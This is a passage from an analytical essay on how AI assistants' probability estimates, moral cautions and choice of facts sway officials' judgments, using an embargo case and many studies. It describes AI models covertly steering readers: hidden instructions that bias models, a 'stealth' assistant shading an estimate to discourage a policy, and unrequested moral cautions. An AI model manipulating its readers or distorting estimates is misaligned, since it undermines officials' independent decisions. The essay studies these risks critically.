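Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares current AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. This is a fair objection to calling the contest a tie, but it doesn't show that a minister who isn't a superforecaster and has ten minutes to read the memo can improve on the assistant's forecast. On questions like those in the tournaments, that minister will usually do best to leave the forecast unchanged, whether enthusiasm or caution tempts them to adjust it.

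An assistant can be more accurate than its reader on average and still be wrong about the case at hand, and people aren't good at telling when. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not raise it significantly where the AI was wrong. The study did not find this asymmetry when people instead solved parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers.

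*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, showing human fact-checkers everything an AI had produced, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made their results worse. A long, calm memo with a confident conclusion might have a similar effect on an official, who could mistake the absence of moral language for a sign that the estimates are sound. This is an inference, since neither of these experiments varied the tone.

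The certainty an AI expresses can affect people even after they stop using it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practiced with an AI that was right 94 percent of the time, then judged 120 new cells without it. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0 or 100 percent, and the rest saw only the AI's verdicts.

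All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, but calibration improved only in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities, where the error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. Novices tend to be overconfident, and the cautious display apparently taught them to use less extreme numbers. The same preprint cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, in which people's confidence moved toward the AI's average confidence. That worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident.

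An agency shouldn't have its assistant understate how certain it is, even for the minister's own good, because the minister has to act on the estimate today and understating certainty distorts it. The experiment also used cell images, so its results may not apply to judgments about foreign cabinets. An agency that wants to train officials' judgment can use past cases whose outcomes are known. For real memos, the experiment adds one more reason to give probabilities, since readers may pick up an assistant's certainty along with its facts.

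### Putting the estimate before the caution

If the agency does allow cautions, it can limit the damage by the way it arranges the memo:

> The assistant estimates a 25 percent chance of talks within six months, a 60 percent chance that hospitals lose power, and a 30 percent chance that they are without it for more than a week. These estimates reflect all the evidence available to the assistant. Separately, it may be wrong to risk patients' lives for a one-in-four chance of talks. This concern is about whether the risk is acceptable, and it does not change any of the probabilities.

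The estimates come first so that the minister can form a view of the facts before reading the moral argument. For an important decision, the minister could also write down a probability before reading the caution. Any later change would then be visible, and the minister could ask what evidence justified it.

Keeping the caution separate also makes the assistant sort facts from value judgments. If the concern rests on a fact, such as the age of the hospitals' generators, that fact belongs with the estimates, and the assistant should revise the 30 percent figure if necessary. Only value judgments should remain under the second heading. The assistant should settle its figures before it drafts that part, or the closing statement might be false.

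The closing statement is meant for a minister who suspects that evidence has been hidden. It may not help one who has come to dislike the embargo, and one result suggests that separating the caution from the estimate could backfire. Thomas and her colleagues expected people to exaggerate the danger less if they could state their disapproval of a parent separately, but UC Irvine reports that they exaggerated it more. The result may not apply to the minister, who only reads a moral judgment, because the participants had to make one themselves. Still, an agency has good reason to compare readers' estimates with and without the caution before relying on this layout.

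Removing cautions wouldn't solve the whole problem either. The students in Finucane's experiment changed their ratings after reading plain facts, so news of the blackouts alone could make talks seem less likely to a minister who finds it upsetting. The minister needs that news to decide, so the best protection is to print the chance of talks next to it. Then nobody has to guess that chance from their feelings about the blackouts.

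## Effects on the independence of human judgment

A minister can improve their calibration by copying the assistant's probabilities, but they may then stop working through such questions and be unable to tell when the assistant is wrong. If the minister's advisers rely on the same assistant, they may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

An assistant can lead advisers to stop reasoning for themselves or to make the same errors, and either can happen without the other. Advisers who each argue with the assistant for an hour are still reasoning, but they may all end up sharing its errors. An adviser who copies an estimate that nobody else has seen has stopped reasoning but hasn't spread an error to the others.

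### Counting independent opinions

As in the earlier example of twenty analysts, averaging removes less error when the analysts' errors are correlated. If n analysts' errors are typically the same size and those of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as good as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of independent judges, and the formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Ten analysts count as ten if r is 0, as about 5.3 if r is 0.1, and as about 1.6 if r is 0.6. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many analysts there are.

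An assistant can raise r without anyone copying it. Suppose each analyst's final estimate is a weighted average of the analyst's own figure and the assistant's, and that all of these figures have unrelated errors of the same size. If the assistant's figure gets weight w, then

r = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

If analysts give the assistant's judgment a weight of 25 percent, r is 0.1, and if they give it 55 percent, r is about 0.6. So analysts who think they are only taking the assistant into account can lose most of their independence as a group.

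The agency may still benefit if the assistant makes each analyst more accurate. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.6, each analyst's typical error must fall by about 45 percent for the group's average to be as good as before. In the 2023 forecasting experiment described earlier, the well-instructed assistant cut errors by 24 percent, which would not have been enough. Current models are much better forecasters, so they may reduce errors enough.

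It isn't clear whether AI has already made human forecasters more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what AI models would have predicted, but no further than expected if people and models were both approaching the truth. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the study had just a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second measurement came soon after February 1, 2023, when few forecasters were probably relying on chatbots. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models tested, so they had less reason to defer to AI than most officials would.

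The formula applies to estimates, which can turn out right or wrong. Ten advisers who disagree about whether the embargo is acceptable may have different values, and averaging their views wouldn't bring the minister closer to a correct answer. But the minister still loses something if all ten adopt one model's values, which can change with an update. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more favorable to sacrificing one person to save several.

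### Experiments on moral advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report asking ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and some of the answers supported the sacrifice while others opposed it. They then showed one of the answers to each participant in an online experiment and asked for a judgment on a version of the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a large stranger onto the track.

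The majority's view of the bridge case depended on ChatGPT's advice. Of the participants it advised in favor of the sacrifice, 63 percent thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25 percent of those it advised against. Attributing the same text to "a moral advisor" made little difference. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still varied with the advice they had read, so most of them had underestimated its influence.

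Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so the effect may be smaller on people who skim. ChatGPT's behavior has also changed since then, and it now identifies the trolley problem and doesn't take sides. The more lasting finding, that ChatGPT's advice influences people's moral judgments, held up in a second experiment with 1,269 participants, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). In that experiment, some of the answers gave a recommendation without an argument.

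| ChatGPT's advice | Thought pushing was right if advised to push | Thought so if advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

Including an argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma. If so, a one-sentence caution could influence a reader as much as one that gives reasons.

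A Russian experiment casts doubt on the value of having an AI give reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, which showed that people will go along with a group's plainly wrong answers. The 165 participants were given 18 moral dilemmas. Some first heard the answers of other people on a video call, who were all following a script. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, which gave either bare answers or answers with a sentence or two of reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against common moral norms. Participants conformed most to the human group (1.12 on a scale where lower scores mean more conformity), then to the AI that gave reasons (1.23), and least to the AI that gave bare answers (1.56).

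Perhaps people need a reason before they accept an answer that seems wrong to them, but not when they are already torn, as many are over the trolley problem. That would fit both results, though neither experiment tested it. In the embargo case, a caution given without reasons would then mostly sway advisers who already have doubts.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the two-week study mentioned earlier, found that people's moral judgments moved closer together after they talked with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had judged an act harshly and for strictness if the participant had judged it mildly. On a nine-point scale, the average harsh rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and the average mild rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The researchers report that the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle doesn't explain this result.

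None of these participants had to answer for a decision, so an experienced minister may be harder to sway.

### Experiments on political opinions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a task closer to a minister's (*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a first budget to an AI model, discussed it with the model, and then submitted a final one. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who worked with the conservative model raised veterans' share by an average of 5.5 percentage points and cut education's by 5.7. Republicans who worked with the liberal model raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

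Of the participants who used a biased model, 54 percent recognized the bias. They were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

In the largest study of persuasion by AI, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message did, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Still, an agency should expect an assistant that answers follow-up questions to influence a minister at least as much as a printed memo does.

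People can absorb a model's opinions even while writing their own. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Some had an assistant whose suggested sentence endings favored one side. Their views moved almost half a point toward that side on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. An analyst who rejects every biased sentence an assistant suggests may therefore still be influenced.

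### Steering with facts

Even an assistant that sticks to description may sway decision makers. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight methods of persuasion and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the issue in moral terms worked worse than the plain instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a memo packed with facts isn't necessarily more reliable.

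Fisher's biased models also influenced people while using about the same persuasive techniques as the neutral model. They differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasized, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. Even the neutral model had an effect, as both Democrats and Republicans became more favorable to two obscure policies that liberals tend to support after asking it about them.

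In her June 2026 research note in the CIA's journal, Pfaff argues that the same thing happens in intelligence work. Generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they construct before they reach any conclusion, and it can do so again each time they return to the problem. An analyst short of time may accept a draft uncritically, so that the finished product reflects the arguments the AI treated as most important. Pfaff also expects AI to push analysts toward mainstream interpretations. She presents no measurements of these effects, but Fisher's budget experiment supports her claim about framing.

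In the embargo case, an assistant could brief all ten advisers on the fuel trade, the cabinet and the chance of talks without mentioning hospitals. The ten might then agree that the embargo raises no moral problem, even though the assistant expressed no moral view.

### A caution as dissent

A caution from an AI assistant could break up that kind of agreement. Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option they prefer, and Pfaff wants intelligence agencies to require such practices when they use AI. Asch found that people conformed much less when even one other person departed from the majority's answer. If nine advisers favor the embargo, the assistant's caution that "it may be wrong to risk patients' lives" could make it easier for the tenth to object.

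But a human dissenter is only one person in a group of ten, whereas an assistant can show the same caution to everyone. If all ten then turn against the embargo for the same reason, the minister has exchanged one shared opinion for another. A caution protects independence best when the group already leans the other way and its members have formed their own views, because reading it earlier may shape those views. None of the experiments above tested a caution on a group that had already agreed, so this is an inference from how people respond to dissent and advice.

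### Loss of skill

An adviser who relies on the assistant for years may lose the ability to work without it, or never develop that ability. Pfaff worries most about junior analysts, who learn judgment by arguing over drafts with their mentors and may do less of that if an assistant answers their questions. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, notes that experts under pressure often decide by recognizing a situation as similar to one they have seen before. Someone who has only read an assistant's conclusions has fewer such experiences to draw on.

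People can also keep making an AI assistant's errors after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong recommendations on one type of sample, and then classified more without it. Warning participants about AI error reduced their tendency to keep making the AI's errors. So a general warning may help with a task that has a clear right answer, but it seems to do much less for opinions.

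Nobody has good figures for skill loss among intelligence analysts. Dstl tried to measure how AI affects them and found it hard, because few analysts are free to take part in trials and nobody knows what would have happened if they had decided differently. Analysts may not notice the loss if they credit their own ability for the assistant's successes. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT with an added reflection step scored 0.21 on an index of self-serving explanations for their results, compared with 0.42 for those who used it freely. An agency could track skill loss by having analysts do some assessments unaided each month and comparing their accuracy over time, though those assessments may be slower and worse.

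### Labeling what the AI contributed

Pfaff recommends marking which parts of an assessment came from AI and describing the prompts used to produce them. The evidence for describing the prompts is much stronger than the evidence for marking the AI-generated parts.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, support rose by 6.3 points.

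General warnings have been less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it but didn't reliably make them less sure they were right. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced a chatbot's success in promoting products by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards undid the effect of the biased writing assistant.

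Disclosure may work better when it tells people which way the assistant is pushing them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports evidence consistent with this from an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom were told that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the transcripts show that people argued back more. But ChatGPT was correcting beliefs that most economists consider mistaken, so the warning left more people with those beliefs. It also lowered participants' trust in AI generally.

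An agency can expect a similar tradeoff. Printing "the assistant had instructions to emphasize effects on civilians" on a memo may help a minister resist a slant, but it may also make the minister doubt a sound 25 percent estimate. A plain AI label has almost no downside and still helps the minister keep track of where memos came from. If seven of ten memos came from the same assistant, the minister should know that before counting them as ten separate opinions.

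### Using several models

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Several researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap and applied the effective-number formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of the same model, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested panels of different models.

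| Source | Panel and task | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 setups, checking product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models, comparing chatbot answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |

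A panel of different models is clearly better than copies of one model. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. But the gain is limited, because Kohli's best single model did at least as well as the whole panel of nine, and models beyond the fifth added little. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of that quality would almost never have all been wrong at once. Human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

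*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on how independent models are expected to perform, since even independent models would tend to fail on the same hard questions. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall. The caution matters more for Spiro's study, in which the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had a correlation of 0.77. A surprising event makes all forecasters miss in the same direction, so part of that correlation does not reflect how the models reason.

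Running three models on the embargo takes little effort, but somebody has to reconcile their answers. Their disagreements are more useful than their agreement. If two models estimate a 25 percent chance of talks and the third estimates 50 percent, an analyst knows to examine why they differ.

### Showing opposing considerations

An assistant could list the main arguments for and against the embargo. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots should give arguments on both sides of moral questions and that users should ask for alternatives, but they tested neither proposal. Fisher's participants often asked for the pros and cons of a policy, yet as a group they still moved toward the biased model's position. A biased model can give strong arguments for one side and weak ones for the other.

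A list also takes up space and can make a lopsided question look balanced. If all ten advisers get the same list, they will probably miss the same arguments. It would be safer to have one adviser write the case against the embargo without the assistant and then compare it with the list.

### Recording one's own view first

Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, writes down his own thoughts before using AI. An adviser could likewise write down a probability estimate and any moral concerns before opening the assistant's memo.

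Stating a judgment before hearing from an AI doesn't make people immune to its influence. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and in Fisher's all stated an opinion before the conversation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed. None of these experiments included a comparison group that skipped the first step, so stating a judgment first might still reduce the influence somewhat.

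Writing a view down can also make people defend it. In Ming's forecasting pilot, the nine people who used AI to check a guess they had already made did worst. An adviser should therefore keep the first view private and be free to abandon it.

Recording first estimates takes each adviser a few minutes and protects the group even if every adviser later adopts the assistant's view. The assistant can't influence estimates made before the advisers see its memo. If ten advisers' first estimates have an r of 0.1, the minister has the equivalent of 5.3 independent opinions on file. If the first estimates of the chance of talks ran from 10 to 45 percent and all ten advisers now say 25, the minister can ask each of them what changed their mind.

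## Deciding when to speak unasked, and in what form

If none of the ten advisers thought of the hospitals before reading the assistant's memo, their first estimates won't show that anything is missing. The finding about the hospitals may exist only in the assistant's fuel model. The assistant can leave it out, state it, or state it and add that the embargo may be wrong. The minister didn't ask for any of these, and each can do damage.

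### Reasons to speak

People who ask a question have already narrowed what they will think about. The minister asked about talks, so the staff collected evidence on talks, and everyone may have overlooked the hospitals without deciding that patients don't matter. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber told students that a useful teacher's primary task is to make them recognize "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts that are awkward for their party's opinions. He added that every party has some, including his own. An assistant fails at this task if it gives a minister only the facts that suit the embargo, or if it raises inconvenient facts only with ministers who favor embargoes.

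Weber's argument supports only stating facts. He thought that stating facts and saying how people should act were entirely different problems, and that a teacher should leave the second to the students.

The patients also have nobody to speak for them. Shipowners who expect to lose money on the embargo will call the minister's office, but patients in another country can't vote for the minister or hire a lobbyist. An assistant could partly make up for this, but the patients didn't choose it either, and it may misjudge what they want. Some of them may hate their government enough to accept months of blackouts. The assistant can more easily justify reporting how many people would probably die, and any evidence of what the population thinks, than objecting on the patients' behalf.

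Avoiding complicity is another possible reason to speak unasked. Someone who helps plan the embargo and keeps quiet about the hospitals seems to share the blame for what happens in them. Weber summarized this view as a duty to resist evil "lest you be co-responsible for an overpowering evil", but he held that no science could settle the conflict between this duty and the Sermon on the Mount. An adviser who speaks up to avoid complicity is therefore already acting on a value judgment.

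In a passage that Pielke quotes, Robert Hutchings, who chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2003 to 2005, set himself a narrower standard. He held himself accountable for telling the truth to people in power and for protecting staff who did the same, but not for the decision to invade Iraq, because he had no say in it. By that standard, a clear sentence about the hospitals is enough, and leaving it out is a failure. The officials who told the software to ignore civilians can be complicit, though it's doubtful that the software itself can be.

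### Reasons to hold back

The minister has a mandate to decide and the assistant doesn't. Weber similarly thought professors shouldn't preach politics in a lecture room, where students must sit in silence for the sake of their careers. He didn't object to professors taking a stand at a public meeting, where opponents could answer.

Unlike the students Weber describes, a minister can argue with the assistant, ignore it or replace it, so this part of his case is weak for ministers. It is stronger for a junior analyst who must run every draft through the assistant and cannot dispute the moral views its developer trained into it.

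Weber also had a deeper reason, which applies to ministers too. He compared ultimate values to warring gods and thought expertise could not decide between them. Even if an assistant has an excellent record of predicting whether foreign governments will negotiate, nobody can compile such a record on whether a one-in-four chance of talks is worth patients' lives. Weber made an exception for discussing the means to an end already chosen. An adviser can say that a goal requires certain means and will bring certain side effects, and can confront the listener with the choice of accepting these or giving up the goal. Such conditional advice lets an assistant help considerably without claiming moral authority.

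A caution such as "this may be wrong" can influence a minister's decision, even though the minister is formally free to overrule it. In the trolley experiments, ChatGPT's moral advice changed people's judgments, and most of them underestimated its influence. The mandate is a reason to prefer forms of speech that let the reader weigh the considerations.

Nobody can dismiss or prosecute an AI assistant for a foolish warning or a fatal omission. An agency can partly make up for this by naming an official to approve the circumstances in which the assistant speaks unasked. That official would be accountable for the policy, though not for every sentence the assistant writes.

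The last reason to hold back is that readers who are warned too often stop listening. Sherman Kent wrote, in lecture notes that Davis found among his papers, that a warning isn't complete until the person warned "hears, believes, and acts." His remedies for excessive warning were modest: analysts should take care not to overload their readers, readers should try not to become numb to warnings, and the two should talk more.

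This is a good argument against frequent cautions, but not against rare ones. Even rare cautions may be ignored, though. In 2004 Hutchings's council told the Bush administration that the insurgency in Iraq was growing and that the American occupation was causing it. Hutchings recalls that nobody on the policy side wanted to consider this. That was because they disliked this particular warning, not because they were tired of warnings in general.

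The reasons to speak mostly support giving the minister facts, and the reasons to hold back mostly count against giving verdicts, so they conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict when the assistant has stated the fact and the minister still seems to miss why it matters.

### Pielke's four roles

Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes four roles for experts, and adds a fifth that he warns against.

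| Role | What the expert does | In the embargo case |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without engaging in the decision | Publishes a study of how hospitals get their power |
| Science arbiter | Answers the decision maker's factual questions | Puts the chance of talks at 25 percent |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the range of options | Gives the chance of talks with the embargo (25 percent), with hospital fuel exempt (22) and with no embargo (20) |
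| Issue advocate | Narrows the options, often to one | Urges the minister to exempt hospital fuel |
| Stealth issue advocate | Hides advocacy behind science | Lowers the 25 percent estimate to discourage the embargo |

Pielke compares an honest broker to a travel website, which lists the available flights without recommending a destination. He insists that his list of roles is complete, so a normative caution must count as advocacy, since it pushes the reader away from an option, even if only slightly. An open caution is still acceptable on his view, because he considers open advocacy essential to democracy and advises only against the stealthy kind.

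An assistant can also convey a value judgment covertly through its choice of facts. Weber called letting "the facts speak for themselves" the most unfair way to put a political position to students. If a memo lists five harms of the embargo but leaves out the people the hostile government will go on jailing without the embargo, it is a case against the embargo even though it states no opinion. A checker can ask whether the assistant would have included an equally serious fact that supported the opposite conclusion.

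According to Pielke, committees are best at arbitration and honest brokering, because one person has biases and rarely knows everything relevant. A panel of AI models is a poor substitute, since their errors overlap so much. It makes more sense for a committee of people to decide in advance which kinds of harm the assistant must always report. Pielke also thinks honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for example when advocacy groups together already cover the options.

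The right role depends on the situation, and Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with national abortion policy. Nearly everyone near a tornado wants to survive it, so an expert who shouts "get to the basement" isn't imposing a value on anyone. People who agree on every medical fact about abortion may still want opposite laws. The embargo partly resembles both cases, because almost nobody wants patients to die, but people disagree about how much risk to patients a chance of peace would justify.

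### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies already have one firm rule about speaking unasked. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued on July 21, 2015, an agency that acquires "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) notes that the duty also covers people who aren't American.

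The directive's duty to warn has several exceptions. An agency can stay silent if the warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources or operations, or if the victim already knows about the threat. It also doesn't have to warn people it reasonably believes to be terrorists, assassins or drug traffickers, or people who are at risk only because they joined an insurgency or another armed conflict. FAS reads the exceptions as covering threats from the US government itself. To protect its sources, an agency can deliver a warning anonymously. In 1995, two decades before the directive, a CIA team in northern Iraq posed as State Department staff when they went to warn an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him.

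The duty to warn began as agency policy. In December 2025 Congress gave it some legal basis through the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*. An agency that warns a US person inside the country must now also tell the FBI director immediately, and the FBI must keep a record. The law refers to Directive 191 "or any successor directive" and leaves existing duties in place. ODNI's official list still included the directive in April 2026, with a note that the agencies' policies were under review.

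In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts. President Vladimir Putin dismissed such warnings as provocations three days before gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall. A duty to warn doesn't oblige the recipient to listen (Newsday, 2024). Russia likewise warned US officials in 2011 that Tamerlan Tsarnaev followed extremist groups, and a government review later found that they hadn't followed up adequately before he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon.

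Outsiders can rarely check whether an agency has met its duty to warn. The directive requires agencies to record the "method, means, and substance" of each warning, according to the appeals court opinion in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*. But when press freedom groups asked whether anyone had warned the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi officials killed in 2018, four agencies refused to confirm or deny having any records. The State Department said it had none, as the Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* recounts.

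Directive 191 wouldn't cover the embargo even if the minister were American. Nobody intends to kill the patients, the threat comes from the minister's own government, and the directive requires warning the victims, not the person making the decision. It also requires the officer to pass on only a fact, that someone plans to kill the missionary, and not a moral judgment about the killing.

The precedent is still useful because it shows that a profession devoted to informing rather than prescribing can require its members to volunteer some things, including threats to foreigners' lives. Accountable officials made the value judgment in advance, in the directive, so individual officers don't have to make their own. An agency can write a similar rule for its assistant. It should at least require an assistant that sorts intercepted messages to alert a human at once if it finds a threat to someone's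 life, whatever the analyst asked it to look for. Human officers can then handle warning the person at risk.

### A procedure

An agency could have its assistant work through five questions.

1. Did the reader ask? If the minister asked whether the embargo is acceptable, the assistant should address that within the agency's rules. The remaining questions are for concerns the minister didn't raise.
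2. Is the harm grave or irreversible, and is the evidence credible and specific? Deaths are both grave and irreversible. A cost that next year's budget can repair usually isn't worth an interruption, and neither is a catastrophe for which the assistant has no evidence.
3. Has the reader probably overlooked it? The assistant can look at the wording of the question, earlier memos and the list of offices that have reviewed the policy. If it still can't tell, it can ask.
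4. What standard does the concern rest on? It may be a law, an aim that the reader has stated, or a value that reasonable people dispute.
5. What is the mildest form that does the job? Of the five forms described earlier, the assistant should start with silence, then try a value-relevant fact, then conditional advice, and only then a normative caution. It should keep recommendations for readers who request them.

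The answer to the fourth question limits what the assistant can say with any authority.

| Standard | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|
| Law | "The sanctions act requires an exemption for medical fuel. This draft has none." |
| The reader's stated aim | "If you still want to win over the population, exempt hospital fuel." |
| A contested value | "Hospitals have a 60 percent chance of losing power." |

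The first sentence is a description because it addresses the factual question of whether a law requires the exemption, not whether the law is good. In the last row, the assistant reports the fact on which the dispute depends but doesn't take a side.

Kent thought a warning that arrives "this afternoon" leaves no time to prepare, while one that arrives a year early will not get anyone to act. The assistant should mention the hospitals before the announcement, while the minister can still change the order without retreating in public.

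### A rule with numbers

The third and fifth questions call for estimates, and a simple rule shows how they fit together. Let q be the chance that the reader has overlooked the point, r the chance that raising it would then change the decision, B the benefit if the decision changes, and c the cost of raising it. The cost includes the reader's time and the attention that later cautions will lose. The assistant should speak when

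q × r × B > c

Suppose r is 0.2, B is 100 and c is 0.4, with B and c on the same arbitrary scale. If there is a 5 percent chance that the minister overlooked the point, the expected benefit of speaking is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1. That is more than c, so the assistant should speak. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected benefit is 0.2, which is less than c, so the assistant should stay silent. The threshold is c/(rB), which is 2 percent in this example.

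These numbers are invented, and an agency would struggle to measure the real ones. The rule is more useful for exposing mistakes, and it has three weaknesses.

B depends on values. A policy change that one minister regards as a gain of 100 may be a loss to another, and in that case the assistant should not steer toward it. So B should come from the law, from the government's stated aims, or from a scale that an accountable official has approved. A large enough B can also justify speaking in almost any case. If B is a million, the assistant should speak even when q is one in ten thousand, and every memo would end up listing conceivable disasters. The second question in the procedure prevents this by requiring credible and specific evidence first.

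Estimating r separately for each reader creates a subtler problem. A minister who has promised the embargo to parliament is unlikely to change course. If that lowers r from 0.2 to 0.02, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 20 percent, and the assistant does not mention the hospitals to the minister who most needs to hear about them. Because this would have the same effect as sycophancy, an agency should set r for each type of decision and let only q vary with what the reader seems to know.

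The assistant also shouldn't exaggerate to raise r. Kent rejected pushing a conclusion beyond the evidence ("It ain't honest. It ain't prudent."), even though he thought this was most likely to jolt officials.

### The price of too many cautions

Suppose 100 briefs contain five neglected harms. One assistant flags 40 briefs and catches all five harms, while another flags eight briefs and catches four. The first assistant is better if we count only the harms each one misses.

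But seven of every eight flags from the first assistant are false alarms, compared with half of the second's. Suppose readers therefore heed 20 percent of the first assistant's flags and 90 percent of the second's. They then act on one harm flagged by the first assistant (5 × 0.2) and 3.6 flagged by the second (4 × 0.9). They also waste more effort on the first, acting on seven of its 35 false alarms compared with 3.6 of the second's four. Readers would have to heed 72 percent of the first assistant's flags to act on as many harms as they do with the second.

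Hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions provides a real-world comparison. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that doctors in different health systems overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87 percent. Doctors therefore heeded 13 percent at the median and 51 percent at best, so the 90 percent in the example was optimistic. If readers heeded 13 percent of the first assistant's flags and 51 percent of the second's, they would act on about 0.7 and 2.0 harms, respectively. The selective assistant would still do better, but by a smaller margin.

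Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. At one medical center described in the same review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75 percent, doctors accepted the system better. But clicking past useless alerts can become a habit, and according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, doctors then miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

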